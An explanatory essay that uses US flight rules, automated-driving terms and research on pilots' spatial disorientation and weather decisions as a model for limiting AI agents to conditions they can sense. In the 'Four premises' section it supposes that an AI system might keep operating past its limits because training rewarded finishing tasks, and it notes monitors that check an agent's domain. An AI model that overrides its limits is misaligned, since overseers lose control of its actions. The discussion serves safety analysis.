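# Visual and instrument flight rules as a model for limiting AI systems to conditions they can sense

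## What do the visual and instrument flight rules require, and what would copying them mean for AI?

Civil aircraft fly under either visual flight rules (VFR) or instrument flight rules (IFR). Under VFR, the pilot controls the aircraft, navigates and avoids other traffic by looking outside. Under IFR, the pilot flies by instruments and follows a clearance, which is air traffic control's authorisation to fly a given route at a given altitude. Regulators permit VFR flight only when the weather is clear enough for the pilot to see. To fly in cloud or fog, pilots need further training, suitable equipment and, in controlled airspace, a clearance.

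The flight rules suggest that developers could limit an autonomous AI system to conditions it can sense reliably, and make it stop or hand the task to a person when its sensing degrades. Carmakers already describe automated driving features in roughly these terms. Whether the idea applies to AI more generally depends on what the flight rules require, which is much more than staying out of cloud. The rules described here are those of the United States; other countries' rules differ in detail.

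### Weather and rules

VFR and IFR are sets of rules, and the weather has separate terms. Visual conditions are at or above the published weather limits for VFR, and instrument conditions are below them. Pilots and controllers often say "IFR weather" to mean instrument conditions, but the distinction matters because either set of rules can apply on a clear day. An airliner crossing the country under a cloudless sky flies under IFR even when the crew can see the ground. Above 18,000 feet it must, because the regulations reserve that airspace (Class A, which reaches up to 60,000 feet) for IFR. The rules forbid VFR flight in instrument conditions, with one narrow exception.

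A pilot on an instrument flight must still look outside. The *Legal Briefing* from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), a US pilots' group, quotes the rule that everyone operating an aircraft must watch for other aircraft whenever the weather permits, whichever flight rules apply. The pilot therefore uses instruments and controllers in addition to sight.

### The visual minima

The limits on VFR, which pilots call minima, mainly concern flight visibility (how far the pilot can see from the cockpit) and the aircraft's distance from cloud. *Chapter 3. Airspace*, in the pilot manual of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, lists the figures from section 91.155 of the federal regulations. The figures vary with the class of airspace. Class B surrounds the busiest airports, C and D surround less busy ones, E includes most other controlled airspace, and G is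 uncontrolled.

| Airspace | Flight visibility | Distance from cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | No VFR flight | No VFR flight |
| Class B | 3 miles | Clear of clouds |
| Classes C and D; Class E below 10,000 ft | 3 miles | 500 ft below, 1,000 ft above, 2,000 ft horizontally |
| Class E at or above 10,000 ft | 5 miles | 1,000 ft below, 1,000 ft above, 1 mile horizontally |
| Class G within 1,200 ft of the ground | 1 mile by day, 3 at night | Clear of clouds by day; at night 500 ft below, 1,000 ft above, 2,000 ft horizontally |
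| Class G higher up, below 10,000 ft | 1 mile by day, 3 at night | 500 ft below, 1,000 ft above, 2,000 ft horizontally |
| Class G more than 1,200 ft above the ground, at or above 10,000 ft | 5 miles | 1,000 ft below, 1,000 ft above, 1 mile horizontally |

Miles are statute miles. Helicopters close to the ground in Class G airspace may fly with less visibility, half a mile by day and 1 mile at night.

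The regulation gives no reasons for its figures, but the required visibility grows with the speed of the traffic, so the time to see and avoid another aircraft stays roughly constant. A VFR pilot avoids a collision by seeing the other aircraft, recognising the danger and turning away, and visibility limits the time available to do this. Two light aircraft meeting head-on at 100 knots each close a gap of 1 mile in about 16 seconds. Below 10,000 feet a general speed limit of 250 knots applies, and two aircraft meeting at that speed close a gap of 3 miles in 19 seconds. Higher up that limit does not apply, and two aircraft at 400 knots each close the required 5 miles in about 20 seconds. The pattern fits less well in Class G by day, where 1 mile would leave two aircraft at the speed limit only six seconds, so the figure makes sense only if traffic there is sparse and slow.

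Distance from cloud serves the same purpose. An aircraft on an instrument flight can come out of a cloud at any moment, and a VFR pilot near it needs room to react. Class B airspace requires VFR pilots only to stay "clear of clouds" because controllers there separate all traffic, including VFR flights.

Around airports whose controlled airspace reaches the ground, the FAA's *§ 91.155* adds a limit on the ceiling, the height of the lowest main cloud layer. Pilots may not fly VFR beneath a ceiling of less than 1,000 feet. They also need 3 miles of visibility on the ground to take off, land or join the traffic circling the airport. If nobody at the airport reports ground visibility, the visibility in flight counts instead, which only the pilot can judge. Away from airports, pilots normally judge visibility themselves, so compliance with an exact legal limit often depends on an estimate made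 through the windscreen.

The minima are also only proxies for what a pilot needs. On a moonless night over water, a pilot can fly legally under visual rules with ten miles of visibility and still have no visible horizon.

The exception to the ban on VFR below the minima is called special VFR. The current text is *§ 91.157 Special VFR weather minimums* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of its regulations. A pilot may fly visually with only 1 mile of visibility, within an airport's controlled airspace and below 10,000 feet, if a controller clears the flight and the aircraft stays out of cloud. At night, the pilot must also be qualified for instrument flight and the aircraft equipped for it. Helicopters are exempt from the 1-mile and daylight conditions but still need the clearance. The regulator reduced the required visibility, removed the 1,000-foot ceiling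 limit and, outside Class B, cut the required distance from cloud to merely staying clear of it. In exchange, it required a small area, a controller who knows about the flight and, at night, a pilot who could cope without being able to see outside.

### What instrument flight requires

Flying by the instruments instead of the view out the window is a fairly small part of instrument flight rules (IFR).

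The eCFR's *Part 61—Certification* bars anyone from commanding an aeroplane under IFR, or in weather below the VFR minima, without an instrument rating or an airline transport licence. The rating requires at least 40 hours of real or simulated instrument flying, 15 of them with an instrument instructor, according to the FAA's *Instrument Airplane Practical Test Prep Checklist*. It also requires 50 hours of cross-country flying in command and one IFR flight of more than 250 nautical miles. To keep flying on instruments, the pilot must have flown six instrument approaches, practised holding (circling near a fixed point while waiting) and followed courses by electronic navigation within the previous six months, in the air or in a simulator. Without that practice the permission lapses automatically, and a pilot who goes more than a further six months without it must pass a proficiency check before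 flying on instruments again.

The aircraft must qualify too. The eCFR's *§ 91.205 Powered civil aircraft with standard U.S. airworthiness certificates* lists the working equipment required under each set of rules. For VFR by day, an aeroplane needs an airspeed indicator, an altimeter, a compass and various engine gauges, but no instrument that shows whether the wings are level, which the pilot must judge by eye. For IFR it must also have an artificial horizon, a gyroscopic direction indicator, a slip-skid indicator and, with a few exceptions, a rate-of-turn indicator. It needs a more precise altimeter, a clock, a generator, and radio and navigation equipment suited to the route.

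Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 91.173 ATC clearance and flight plan required* (2018), a pilot must file a flight plan and receive a clearance before entering controlled airspace under IFR. The pilot then gives up most of the freedom that VFR allows. The eCFR's *§ 91.181 Course to be flown* requires the aircraft to follow the centreline of its airway, or the direct line between navigation points, unless a controller authorises something else or the pilot has to manoeuvre around other traffic. In return, controllers keep the aircraft separated from other aircraft and from obstacles everywhere except in Class G airspace, as the magazine Flying's *Airspace Review* explains. The FAA's *§ 91.185 IFR operations*, which also contains the radio-failure rule, requires the pilot to report unforecast weather and anything else that affects safety to controllers.

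That radio-failure rule may be the most useful of these rules for thinking about machines that lose contact with their supervisors. An aircraft in cloud cannot stop and wait. Under the eCFR's *§ 91.185 IFR operations*, a pilot whose radio fails in visual conditions, or who reaches them after the failure, must stay in them and land as soon as practicable. A pilot still in cloud must fly the route in the last clearance. If the controllers assigned no route, the pilot flies the one they said to expect or, if they gave none, the one in the flight plan. The altitude is the highest of the last one assigned, the minimum for IFR on that stretch, and any that the controllers said to expect. The section also sets when to begin the descent.

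The radio-failure procedure works because pilots and controllers both know it beforehand. According to the FAA's *Section 4. Two-way Radio Communications Failure*, controllers manage the surrounding traffic on the assumption that the aircraft without radio contact is following the procedure. The pilot may still depart from the rules as far as an emergency requires, and decides whether there is an emergency.

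### Who may switch from one to the other

Switching to instruments when you can no longer see is wrong for a pilot without an instrument rating and could be fatal, yet people who use the flight rules as a metaphor tend to reduce them to that instruction. The FAA's *Section 2. Emergency Services Available to Pilots* warns that many pilots without the rating cannot keep control of an aircraft in cloud, and a University of Illinois experiment measured in 1954 how little time they have before they lose control.

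Under the same FAA guidance, a pilot in difficulty without an instrument rating should land safely in visual conditions if that is still possible, and should not ask for a heading or an approach that leads into instrument weather. If visual flight is no longer possible, the pilot should tell the controller so, admit to having no instrument rating, and declare distress. Only a pilot who is instrument-rated and in current practice, in an aircraft with the right instruments, should ask for an IFR clearance. The FAA cautions that a controller often cannot tell whether a suggested heading will take the aircraft into cloud, so the pilot has to keep describing the weather and remains responsible for flying safely even while following the controller's advice.

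Switching from VFR to IFR in flight is routine for a qualified pilot. AOPA's *Filing on the fly* describes how an instrument pilot on a VFR flight can call a controller when the cloud thickens and file an IFR plan. The pilot normally gets the clearance before entering the cloud. According to an unofficial copy of the FAA's order for controllers, *Section 2. Emergency Assistance*, controllers ask whether the pilot is qualified for instrument flight and capable of it, then take the flight plan and issue the clearance.

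The weak point is that the controller has to take the pilot's word. AOPA's *Disoriented in Des Moines* recounts an incident in which the pilot of a light aircraft set out under VFR for a destination that turned out to have instrument weather, and accepted an IFR clearance on the way. The approach controller soon realised that the pilot should not be flying in cloud, but only after the clearance had been issued.

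For AI, somebody must train, test and equip a system for "instrument mode" before the system needs it, and somebody other than the system should know that this was done. Like a pilot without an instrument rating, a system without that preparation can only stay in conditions it can sense, return to them, or call for help early enough for the help to be useful.

### The vocabulary of automated driving

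Engineers of automated cars already have terms for this sort of limit. The standard source is J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018), published by the engineering standards body SAE International and since revised. Three of its definitions are relevant here.

An automated system's **operational design domain** (ODD) is the set of conditions its makers designed it to operate in. It can include limits on weather, geography, time of day, and type of road or traffic. One of SAE's examples is a feature that drives only on motorway-type roads with controlled access, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings.

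**Fallback** is the response when the system has a relevant failure or the vehicle leaves its ODD (an ODD exit). A person can resume driving or bring the vehicle to a safe state, or the system can bring it to a safe state itself.

A **minimal risk condition** is the state to which the person or the system brings the vehicle, to reduce the risk of a crash, when a trip cannot or should not continue. It may mean stopping in the lane, pulling onto the shoulder or driving back to the depot. (The UN's 2026 rules on automated driving say "mitigated risk condition".)

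SAE sorts automation into levels, and the boundary between levels 3 and 4 depends on who handles fallback. A level 3 system can do all the driving within its ODD but may need a person to take over. When it does, it issues a "request to intervene" and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the person gets ready. A level 4 system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without anyone's help. SAE notes that driving and fallback are distinct functions, and that a system that can do one cannot necessarily do the other. Similarly, a pilot who flies well in clear weather cannot necessarily fly safely in cloud.

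The match with the flight rules is loose in at least two ways. First, VFR minima are law, and the same figures bind every pilot in a given piece of airspace. J3016 is descriptive and imposes no requirements, so under SAE's scheme the ODD is whatever the manufacturer designed for. Second, an ODD need not have anything to do with perception. Another of SAE's examples is a vehicle that runs only on a particular military base, by daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. The flight rules suggest a narrower kind of ODD, one whose boundary lies where the system's sensing fails.

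The idea can also be applied beyond vehicles to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps by using tools and acting on other systems. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) describes the usual design, in which a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to generate more text) decides at each step whether to call a tool, such as a command line or another agent, or to reply to the user.

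Some researchers have already proposed giving such systems an ODD. Khlaaf suggested extending the concept from cars to AI in general in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023). *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) describes a design with a monitor that checks whether an agent is still inside its domain.

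### Four premises

Stripped of its aircraft, the proposal to copy the flight rules rests on four claims about an AI system:

1. Someone can specify the conditions in which it is safe.
2. The system, or something watching it, can detect when it has left those conditions.
3. At that point a safe exit exists, or a competent successor is ready to take over.
4. The system and the people running it will obey the limit.

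None of these is trivially true even of flying, and each could be false of AI for reasons of its own.

Aviation could specify its safe conditions as a couple of distances because every VFR pilot needs to see roughly the same things. In making the case for an ODD, Khlaaf argues that developers of general-purpose models have defined no operating envelope, and that the number of possible uses makes the models' risk intractable to evaluate. Agents make this harder. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* separates domain-specific agents from general-purpose ones, which may control a whole computer by keyboard and mouse or run commands and edit files with access to the internet. Minima are fairly easy to imagine for an agent that only rebooks train tickets, but for a general-purpose agent it is not obvious what would correspond to visibility or how anyone would measure it.

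An AI system could still cause harm inside a well-drawn ODD. Khlaaf complains that AI developers treat a system that works as intended as if it were therefore harmless. Safety engineers distinguish the two, because a system can meet its specification exactly and still cause harm. VFR has the same gap, since a pilot over dark water can follow the rules and still be in danger.

Pilots can usually see fog, and weather stations report it independently, but an AI system may have to judge the quality of its inputs from those same inputs. Adding a second detector may help less than expected. Engineers can measure how often a mechanical part fails and fit a spare, because such failures are largely random. Khlaaf points out that software failures are systematic, meaning that they follow from the design and recur in the same circumstances. Two copies of one model would then tend to be wrong together,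 and comparing them could reveal no problem even when neither was fit to continue.

The advice to an unrated pilot on getting out of cloud assumes that clear air is within reach or a controller is available. The nearest equivalent for an agent is to abstain or ask. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends this for high-stakes uses, because an agent that asks for clarification or declines to act is preferable to one that is confidently wrong. That seems right before a task begins. Halfway through, however, stopping may leave a payment sent but unrecorded or a database half moved. Stopping is then unsafe, as switching off the engine would be for an aircraft in cloud. Handing the task to a person at that point is a separate problem, because they have to understand what the agent has done before they can do anything useful about it.

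The assumption easiest to overlook in technical proposals is that the limits will be obeyed. A pilot can know the weather minima, see cloud ahead and fly on anyway. A controller can refuse a clearance, but a VFR pilot in open country needs none, so the limit there depends on the pilot keeping to it. An AI system might likewise continue past its limits because its training rewarded finishing tasks. Its operators might also widen its permitted domain or switch off the monitor, because an agent that keeps stopping is expensive.

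## Why does a pilot lose control soon after losing sight of the horizon?

A pilot without instrument training loses control in cloud because the sense of balance cannot replace sight of the horizon. In a turning aircraft, it gives the pilot a false feeling of which way is up. Aviation specialists call this spatial disorientation, a mistaken sense of the aircraft's position, motion or attitude (whether it is banked, climbing or diving). Bryan, Stonecipher and Aron (1954), in *180-Degree Turn Experiment*, measured how soon twenty pilots lost control without a view outside, then taught the same pilots to escape. Later accounts usually leave out this training.

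### Why a banked aircraft feels level

The inner ear has two kinds of motion sensor, one of which, the semicircular canals, senses rotation. Each canal is a ring of fluid with a flexible membrane across it. When the head turns, the fluid lags behind and bends the membrane, and hair cells in the membrane signal the rotation to the brain. This works well for ordinary head movements, which are short. Stott (2013) explains in *Orientation and disorientation in aviation* that if the rotation continues at a steady rate, the membrane slowly springs back and the sense of turning dies away. When the rotation stops, the membrane bends the other way and the pilot feels a turn in the opposite direction.

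The sensation fades in about 15 seconds, according to AOPA's *Which Way Is Up?*, and a slow enough roll produces none. In the laboratory, people do not notice a brief rotation until it reaches about 2.5 degrees per second, and Stott expects the threshold to be much higher for a distracted pilot. An aircraft rolling at 2 degrees per second reaches a 30-degree bank in 15 seconds.

The otolith organs sense linear force, including gravity. In a properly flown turn, the net force presses the pilot straight down into the seat however steep the bank, so the otoliths signal "upright". The only clue is that the pilot feels heavier, by about 10 per cent in a 25-degree bank at constant height and by 100 per cent in a 60-degree bank. This extra weight feels the same whether the turn is to the left or the right.

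Tribukait, Bergsten and colleagues (2023), in *Visual measures of perceived roll tilt in pilots during coordinated flight*, tested eight young Swedish air force pilots in flight. Each sat in darkness in the back of a jet while another pilot held it in a 60-degree left bank for about six minutes. During the turn, they adjusted a glowing line until it seemed level with the horizon outside. Their settings indicated an average perceived bank of 43 degrees at first and 22 degrees by the end, when one pilot felt almost level. Three of the eight felt at some point that they were banked to the right, although they knew the turns would be to the left, and the averages exclude those readings.

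An accidental bank would probably be harder to feel than the Swedish turns, which began briskly and doubled the pilots' weight while they concentrated on nothing else. Non-pilots do worse even with those clues. In a centrifuge that imitates such a turn, they typically perceive only 30 to 40 per cent of the tilt at first and almost none after several minutes.

An accelerometer bolted to the aircraft would indicate "level" in a banked turn, just as a pilot's balance organs do, because both measure the net force and cannot separate gravity from the effect of turning. Stott rejects the view that human balance organs are simply not good enough for flying. Birds have the same organs, and a hooded falcon will not fly. One Royal Air Force pilot flew transport aircraft for ten years before doctors discovered that his balance organs did not work at all.

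### A false signal

To the pilot, a false sense of being level feels exactly like being level. Stott cites a survey of British military accidents from 1983 to 2002. In 85 per cent of those that involved disorientation, the crew had still not recognised it when the crash became inevitable. In a separate survey, military pilots described more than 300 incidents in their own words and used the word "illusion" only once.

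In one of Stott's cases, a helicopter was approaching a North Sea oil platform on a foggy night with no visible horizon. Its nose gradually rose to 22 degrees above level. The recorded forces did not change direction, so the crew felt level throughout and unconsciously judged the position of the platform's lights against that feeling. Seconds before the helicopter hit the sea 300 metres short of the platform, they believed they were high above it and about to overshoot. Everyone survived. The helicopter had instruments, but both pilots were looking outside for the landing deck.

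This makes it hard to follow a rule such as "stop when you can no longer sense", because a failing sense gives no warning. AI models can also be confidently wrong. A pilot can at least notice that the view has gone, though it often goes gradually. Bryan and colleagues warn that an occasional glimpse of the ground is not enough to fly by, and that flying half by eye and half by instruments is extremely dangerous. The FAA therefore advises VFR pilots who cannot control the aircraft's attitude by the natural horizon to consider themselves in instrument conditions and treat the situation as an emergency, whatever the official weather.

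A backup helps only if it fails in a different way from the sense it replaces. An accelerometer would give the same wrong indication of bank as the pilot's inner ear. The cockpit's turn indicator works in cloud because its gyroscope keeps responding to a steady turn long after the inner ear's semicircular canals have stopped.

### How pulling back makes it worse

Most pilots who lose control in cloud do so in what aviators call a graveyard spiral. Bryan and colleagues describe how it develops. Soon after entering cloud, the aircraft begins to turn, perhaps because of a gust, a slight imbalance or the pilot's own movement of the controls. The pilot does not notice the turn, or notices and fails to correct it. The bank steepens, the nose drops and the speed rises. The pilot notices the speed and pulls back on the controls to raise the nose, which tightens the turn. The nose drops further, the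 speed rises again, and the pilot pulls harder.

Pulling back is the right response to a dive when the wings are level, but in a steep bank it moves the nose mostly sideways, around the turn. Lift acts at right angles to the wings, so at 60 degrees of bank only half of it holds the aircraft up, and most of any extra lift goes into turning. The pilot needs to level the wings before raising the nose, but has no reason to if the wings already feel level.

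The aircraft also contributes to the loss of control. Most light aircraft are stable in pitch and, left alone, return to the speed the pilot has trimmed them for. They are much less stable in a bank, because the outer wing travels faster than the inner one and produces more lift, which can roll the aircraft further into the turn.

A pilot who levels the wings may then feel that the aircraft is banked the other way and roll back into the turn. Pilots call this sensation "the leans". Instrument-rated pilots get it too, but Stott considers it seldom dangerous to them because they have learned to follow the instruments despite the feeling.

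Coming out of the cloud may not save the pilot, because the instinct on seeing the ground is to pull up hard. Bryan and colleagues calculated that an abrupt pull-up at 200 miles per hour in their test aircraft, a Beechcraft Bonanza, would put a load of about nine times the aircraft's weight on the wings. The makers had designed the plane to withstand at most 6.6 times its weight.

The less common way to lose control is the "roller coaster". The pilot stares at the airspeed indicator and altimeter, the two instruments most familiar from visual flying, and tries to hold their readings steady. Both instruments lag behind the aircraft's motion, so each correction comes too late, and the climbs and dives grow until the aircraft breaks up.

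### Twenty pilots without a horizon

AOPA's charitable foundation asked the University of Illinois for a short course to teach pilots without an instrument rating how to get out of cloud. To see what difference the course made, Bryan and colleagues first tested pilots who had not taken it.

The twenty volunteers were aged 19 to 60. Nineteen held private licences and one was a student. They had between 31 and 1,625 hours of flying experience, but none had flown on instruments, even in simulated conditions, and none had flown a Bonanza alone. Amber plastic over the windows and blue goggles on the pilot blocked the view outside but left the instrument panel visible. Each pilot then tried to fly straight and level.

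All twenty pilots failed. Nineteen entered a graveyard spiral, and one pulled the nose up so far that the instructor had to prevent a violent stall called a whip-stall. The pilots lasted 178 seconds on average, but their times ranged from 20 to 480 seconds. Seven lasted 65 seconds or less, and four lasted at least six minutes.

Those times run until the pilot reached what Bryan and colleagues called an "incipient dangerous" condition, not until a crash. Such a condition was a stall, a bank of more than 45 degrees, a speed above normal fast cruise, or a long and obvious loss of height or direction. In practice, timing stopped when the instructor told the pilot to lift the goggles. In the spirals, the instructor took over at 185 miles per hour, and the aircraft reached about 200 before he recovered it, close to its limit of 202. Most of the pilots had started only 1,750 feet above the ground,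 so few had much time left.

Bryan and colleagues deliberately made the test hard. They covered the artificial horizon, the gyroscopic direction indicator and the rate-of-climb indicator, which left the instruments required for VFR plus a turn indicator. They loaded the aircraft to its maximum weight, with the balance point about as far back as the rules allowed, which makes an aircraft less stable in pitch. They reasoned that a pilot who could learn the escape procedure in this aircraft could learn it in any light single-engined one.

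That was sensible for testing a course, but it makes 178 seconds a poor estimate of how long a pilot would keep control in a familiar aircraft with a full set of instruments. The FAA's current handbook gives about 10 minutes for pilots who have never learned instrument flying or have lost the skill, citing accident statistics it does not identify. However, Aviation Safety's *Survive Inadvertent IMC The Old-Fashioned Way* (IMC stands for instrument meteorological conditions) points out that few light aircraft had gyroscopic instruments in 1954. Covering them therefore left the volunteers with roughly the same instruments as most private pilots of the time.

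The first flight was also meant to persuade. In the bulletin's suggested briefing, the instructor predicts that a normal pilot's attempt will be "dramatically unsuccessful". Hearing this may have made some volunteers give up sooner, but it can hardly explain why all twenty failed.

### "Where he sees it"

The first attempt startled all the volunteers, however much visual flying they had done. One with about 500 hours lasted 124 seconds. Bryan and colleagues blame a common belief that a pilot can learn instrument flying gradually, by going up in worse and worse visibility. They write that the difference between visual and instrument flying is "not how much the pilot sees, but where he sees it". An instrument pilot's reference points are inside the aircraft rather than outside it, as they are in visual flying.

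Their colleagues at the university had found that a fairly inexperienced pilot could fly reasonably safely with only a tiny view outside. So a pilot can keep control while a little of the horizon is visible, then suddenly lose it when the horizon disappears. Flying well in haze is therefore weak evidence of how a pilot will do in cloud.

Practising with the instruments in clear weather can mislead pilots too. The FAA warns that they may overestimate their ability to fly by the attitude indicator (the artificial horizon), because they are also using the real horizon without realising it. The only way to find out how well they fly by the indicator alone is to block their view of the real horizon. Anyone testing an AI system has a similar problem, since good results in normal conditions do not show which inputs the system depended on.

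### Getting back out

Bryan and colleagues did not try to make instrument pilots of their volunteers. They taught a procedure that leaves the pilot very little flying to do, and fixed it to the instrument panel on a card. Throughout, the pilot keeps the needle of the turn indicator centred, using only the rudder pedals. The steps are:

1. Take both hands off the control wheel.
2. Lower the landing gear, which adds drag and slows the aircraft.
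3. Reduce power to a little above idling.
4. Set the trim to a mark that makes the aircraft settle at 95 miles per hour.
5. Set the propeller and throttle to positions that hold a constant height at that speed.
6. Read the compass and work out the opposite of the heading that led into the cloud.
7. Turn gently towards it with the rudder.
8. Stop the turn early or late, to allow for the compass's known errors.
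9. Centre the needle and check the heading.
10. If clear air does not appear within a few minutes, reduce power by a set amount and descend slowly.

The gentle turn is at three-quarters of the standard rate of 3 degrees per second, so half a circle takes 80 seconds.

The procedure works because the aircraft can stabilize its own pitch but will not reliably correct its bank. With the pitch stable, the trim setting fixes the speed and the throttle setting fixes the height. Somebody has found and marked both settings beforehand in clear weather, so the pilot only has to control the bank, using one instrument. Bryan and colleagues considered letting go of the wheel the hardest step psychologically and in many respects the most important. Letting go stops the pilot from acting on a false sense of what the aircraft is doing.

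Eighteen of the volunteers were ready for the final test after four lessons, and the other two needed a fifth. They had flown for an average of just over two hours without a view outside, including both tests. Each then flew three simulated encounters with cloud, helped only by the weather information a pilot could get by radio. To succeed, they had to avoid any dangerous condition and finish the turn within 30 degrees of the right track.

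The volunteers succeeded in 59 of the 60 trials. In the one failure, a pilot forgot step 5 and sank steadily until the instructor spoke up at about 100 feet above the ground. The same pilot succeeded in the next two attempts. Afterwards, each volunteer had a free attempt to try their own ideas. Two held the wheel to damp the aircraft's pitching, but this made the pitching worse, so they let go.

There was no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the Bonanza and the goggles, but that is unlikely to be the main reason successes rose from none in 20 to 59 in 60. The test also left out much of what makes a real encounter difficult, and Bryan and colleagues acknowledge most of it. Their pilots knew that an instructor would rescue them, so they had no reason to panic. They also didn't have to decide when to begin the procedure, because putting on the goggles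 was the cue. Bryan and colleagues doubt that a pilot could still carry out the procedure six months later without practice.

### An exit skill and an operating skill

The bulletin calls the procedure a way to "fly out" of cloud, not to "fly through" it. The volunteers needed about two hours of instrument practice to learn it, while an instrument rating now requires at least 40. Much of the difference is because a pilot who turns back does not need to navigate to a destination, fly an approach or fit in with other traffic.

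Some pilots objected that graduates might use the procedure to keep flying through cloud. In response, Bryan and colleagues added an exercise in which the instructor asks the pilot to fly to a particular airport without a view outside, to show that the pilot cannot do it. Bryan and colleagues give no data on whether graduates later took more risks with the weather.

US regulators soon wrote the distinction into law. The Federal Aviation Agency, as the FAA was then called, issued *Civil Air Regulations Amendment 20-12* (1959), which took effect in March 1960. The amendment required new private pilots to show that, with their view outside blocked, they could recover from the start of a spiral and turn 180 degrees to within 20 degrees of the correct heading. Examiners were to look for safe control rather than precision. The agency stated that this training would "convey no instrument flying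 privileges".

The same separation could be useful for AI. Developers could build and test a way for a system to withdraw from conditions it cannot handle long before it could work in them. Passing that test would not qualify the system to keep operating in those conditions. However, the Illinois procedure depended on an aircraft stable enough to be left alone and on settings worked out in advance, and an AI system may have neither.

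AOPA's foundation offered the escape course to the public from October 1958, and more than 1,200 pilots took it in 18 months. According to Aviation Safety, a broader course that had pilots use their hands on the controls again replaced it after the 1960 rule. But the 178-second figure became famous. AOPA's *The lost lessons of ‘178 seconds to live’* traces the story to a 1993 article in an FAA magazine, which counted down the last moments of an imaginary pilot. Transport Canada's leaflet *178 seconds* advises anyone who flies into bad weather without instrument training to start counting.

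Private pilots in the United States now need at least three hours of instrument training, and their test covers climbs, descents and navigation equipment as well as the turn back. Aviation Safety questions whether this is enough. The Illinois volunteers needed most of that time to learn a single procedure, even with a checklist, and a simpler skill practised more thoroughly might be more reliable in an emergency.

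## Why do pilots fly on when the rule tells them to stop?

VFR flights that continue into instrument conditions have long caused accidents. AOPA set up a safety foundation in 1950 that began by trying to reduce these accidents, according to GAJSC's *FlySafe Flyer* (2026), a safety newsletter for general aviation (roughly, all civil flying outside the airlines). Some pilots misjudge the weather, while others see what it is like and fly on anyway. A better sensor would help an AI system that misjudges its conditions, but not one that detects them correctly and continues anyway.

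### A rare accident that usually kills

AOPA's latest annual report covers 2024, when the United States had 1,064 general aviation accidents, 164 of them fatal. Non-commercial aeroplanes had 23 weather accidents, 14 of them fatal, and the most common type was VFR flight into instrument conditions, according to AIN's *AOPA Air Safety Institute Reports Lower GA Accident Rates for 2024* (2026). AVweb's *GA Accident Rates Fall, Flights Increase* notes that the report for 2023 listed ten accidents of that type, all fatal.

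The FAA's *Silver Linings, Silver Bullets, and Other Fictions* counts 180 such accidents over the ten years to 2023. More than 82 per cent were fatal, and 268 people died. Of all general aviation aeroplane accidents from 2016 to 2025, 17 per cent were fatal, according to figures in *Loss of Control Leads GA Fatalities, NTSB Data Shows* (Walsh, 2026).

These figures cover only accidents, so they do not show how often pilots break the rule. They leave out pilots who stray into cloud and come out unharmed, so the chance of dying in any one encounter must be lower than 82 per cent. The counts also miss some deaths. The AOPA's *Safety Spotlight* found 111 fatal accidents from 2008 to 2020 that investigators had classified under this heading. In another 97 it was a contributing factor, but they had classified most of those as loss of control or as flying a controllable aircraft into the ground.

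Many of the pilots were trained to fly in cloud: about 45 per cent of those in the FAA's set and nearly a third of those in AOPA's held an instrument rating. Most had time to turn back, since 71 per cent of AOPA's fatal accidents happened en route and 69 per cent in daylight. The FAA found some degree of intent in more than 40 per cent of its cases, ranging from a quick dash through a small cloud to taking off when VFR flight was plainly impossible.

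### Misjudging the weather

Wiegmann and Goh (2000), in *Visual Flight Rules (VFR) Flight into Adverse Weather*, tested 32 pilots without an instrument rating in a desktop flight simulator. The pilots came from the University of Illinois training programme, and 20 were still students. Each flew a solo trip of 85 nautical miles, which took about an hour and began under an overcast sky with 5 miles of visibility and a ceiling of 5,000 feet. After about 45 minutes, Wiegmann and Goh cut the visibility to 2 miles, below the VFR minimum, and the ceiling to 1,500 feet. The pilots then had five minutes to flip a switch if they wanted to divert.

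Ten pilots diverted and 22 flew on. After the screen went blank, Wiegmann and Goh asked them how far they had been able to see. Those who had diverted estimated the visibility correctly on average. Those who had flown on overestimated it by an average of 1.4 miles, so a typical pilot among them believed it was about 3.4 miles, which would have been legal. Both groups thought the cloud was more than 2,000 feet higher than it was.

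The pilots who flew on had no more experience than the others, but they rated their own skill slightly higher. They also thought that pilot error would cause 39 per cent of accidents in general but only 21 per cent of any accidents they might have themselves. The pilots who diverted put both figures at just under 30 per cent.

A misjudgement of visibility could explain why these pilots continued, but they gave their estimates only after deciding. Someone who has just chosen to fly on has a reason to remember the air as clearer than it was. Because of the five-minute limit, a pilot who would have turned back after six minutes was also counted as continuing.

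Other experiments make misjudgement more plausible. In *Pilot Weather Assessment*, another simulator study, pilots tended to overestimate the ceiling when visibility was good. Those with an instrument rating were no better than the rest at judging the ceiling and worse at judging visibility. Long experience may not help much either. When 24 pilots with 156 to 40,000 flying hours estimated the weather category at particular places, they were rarely right but still confident.

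### Seeing it and pressing on

A plan continuation error is keeping to the original plan after circumstances have changed enough to require a new one. In a 1994 analysis of airline accidents, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, found that crews' tactical decision errors contributed to about two-thirds of the accidents. Roughly three-quarters of those errors were plan continuation errors.

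One explanation is prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. People tend to gamble to avoid a certain loss but prefer a certain gain to a gamble. A pilot who diverts is sure to lose time and money, while one who flies on may lose nothing. Wiegmann and Goh describe an experiment in which O'Hare and Smitheram (1995) made pilots less likely to continue by presenting diverting as a gain and flying on as a loss. The effect did not appear among pilots who framed the choice for themselves.

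Pilots may also fly on because of sunk cost, meaning what they have already invested in the flight. If so, those who meet bad weather late should press on further than those who meet it early. Wiegmann, Goh and O'Hare (2002), in *The Role of Situation Assessment and Flight Experience in Pilots' Decisions*, tested this in a simulator and found the opposite. Pilots who met the weather early flew further into it before diverting and were more optimistic about the conditions. This result favours misjudgement of the weather over sunk cost as the explanation.

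Evidence from other simulator studies is mixed on whether sunk cost makes pilots fly on. In a simulated coastal flight under low cloud, pilots who had already flown a long way were more inclined to continue. In another experiment, pilots given a financial motive flew on longer than the others when bad weather came early in the flight, when sunk cost should matter least.

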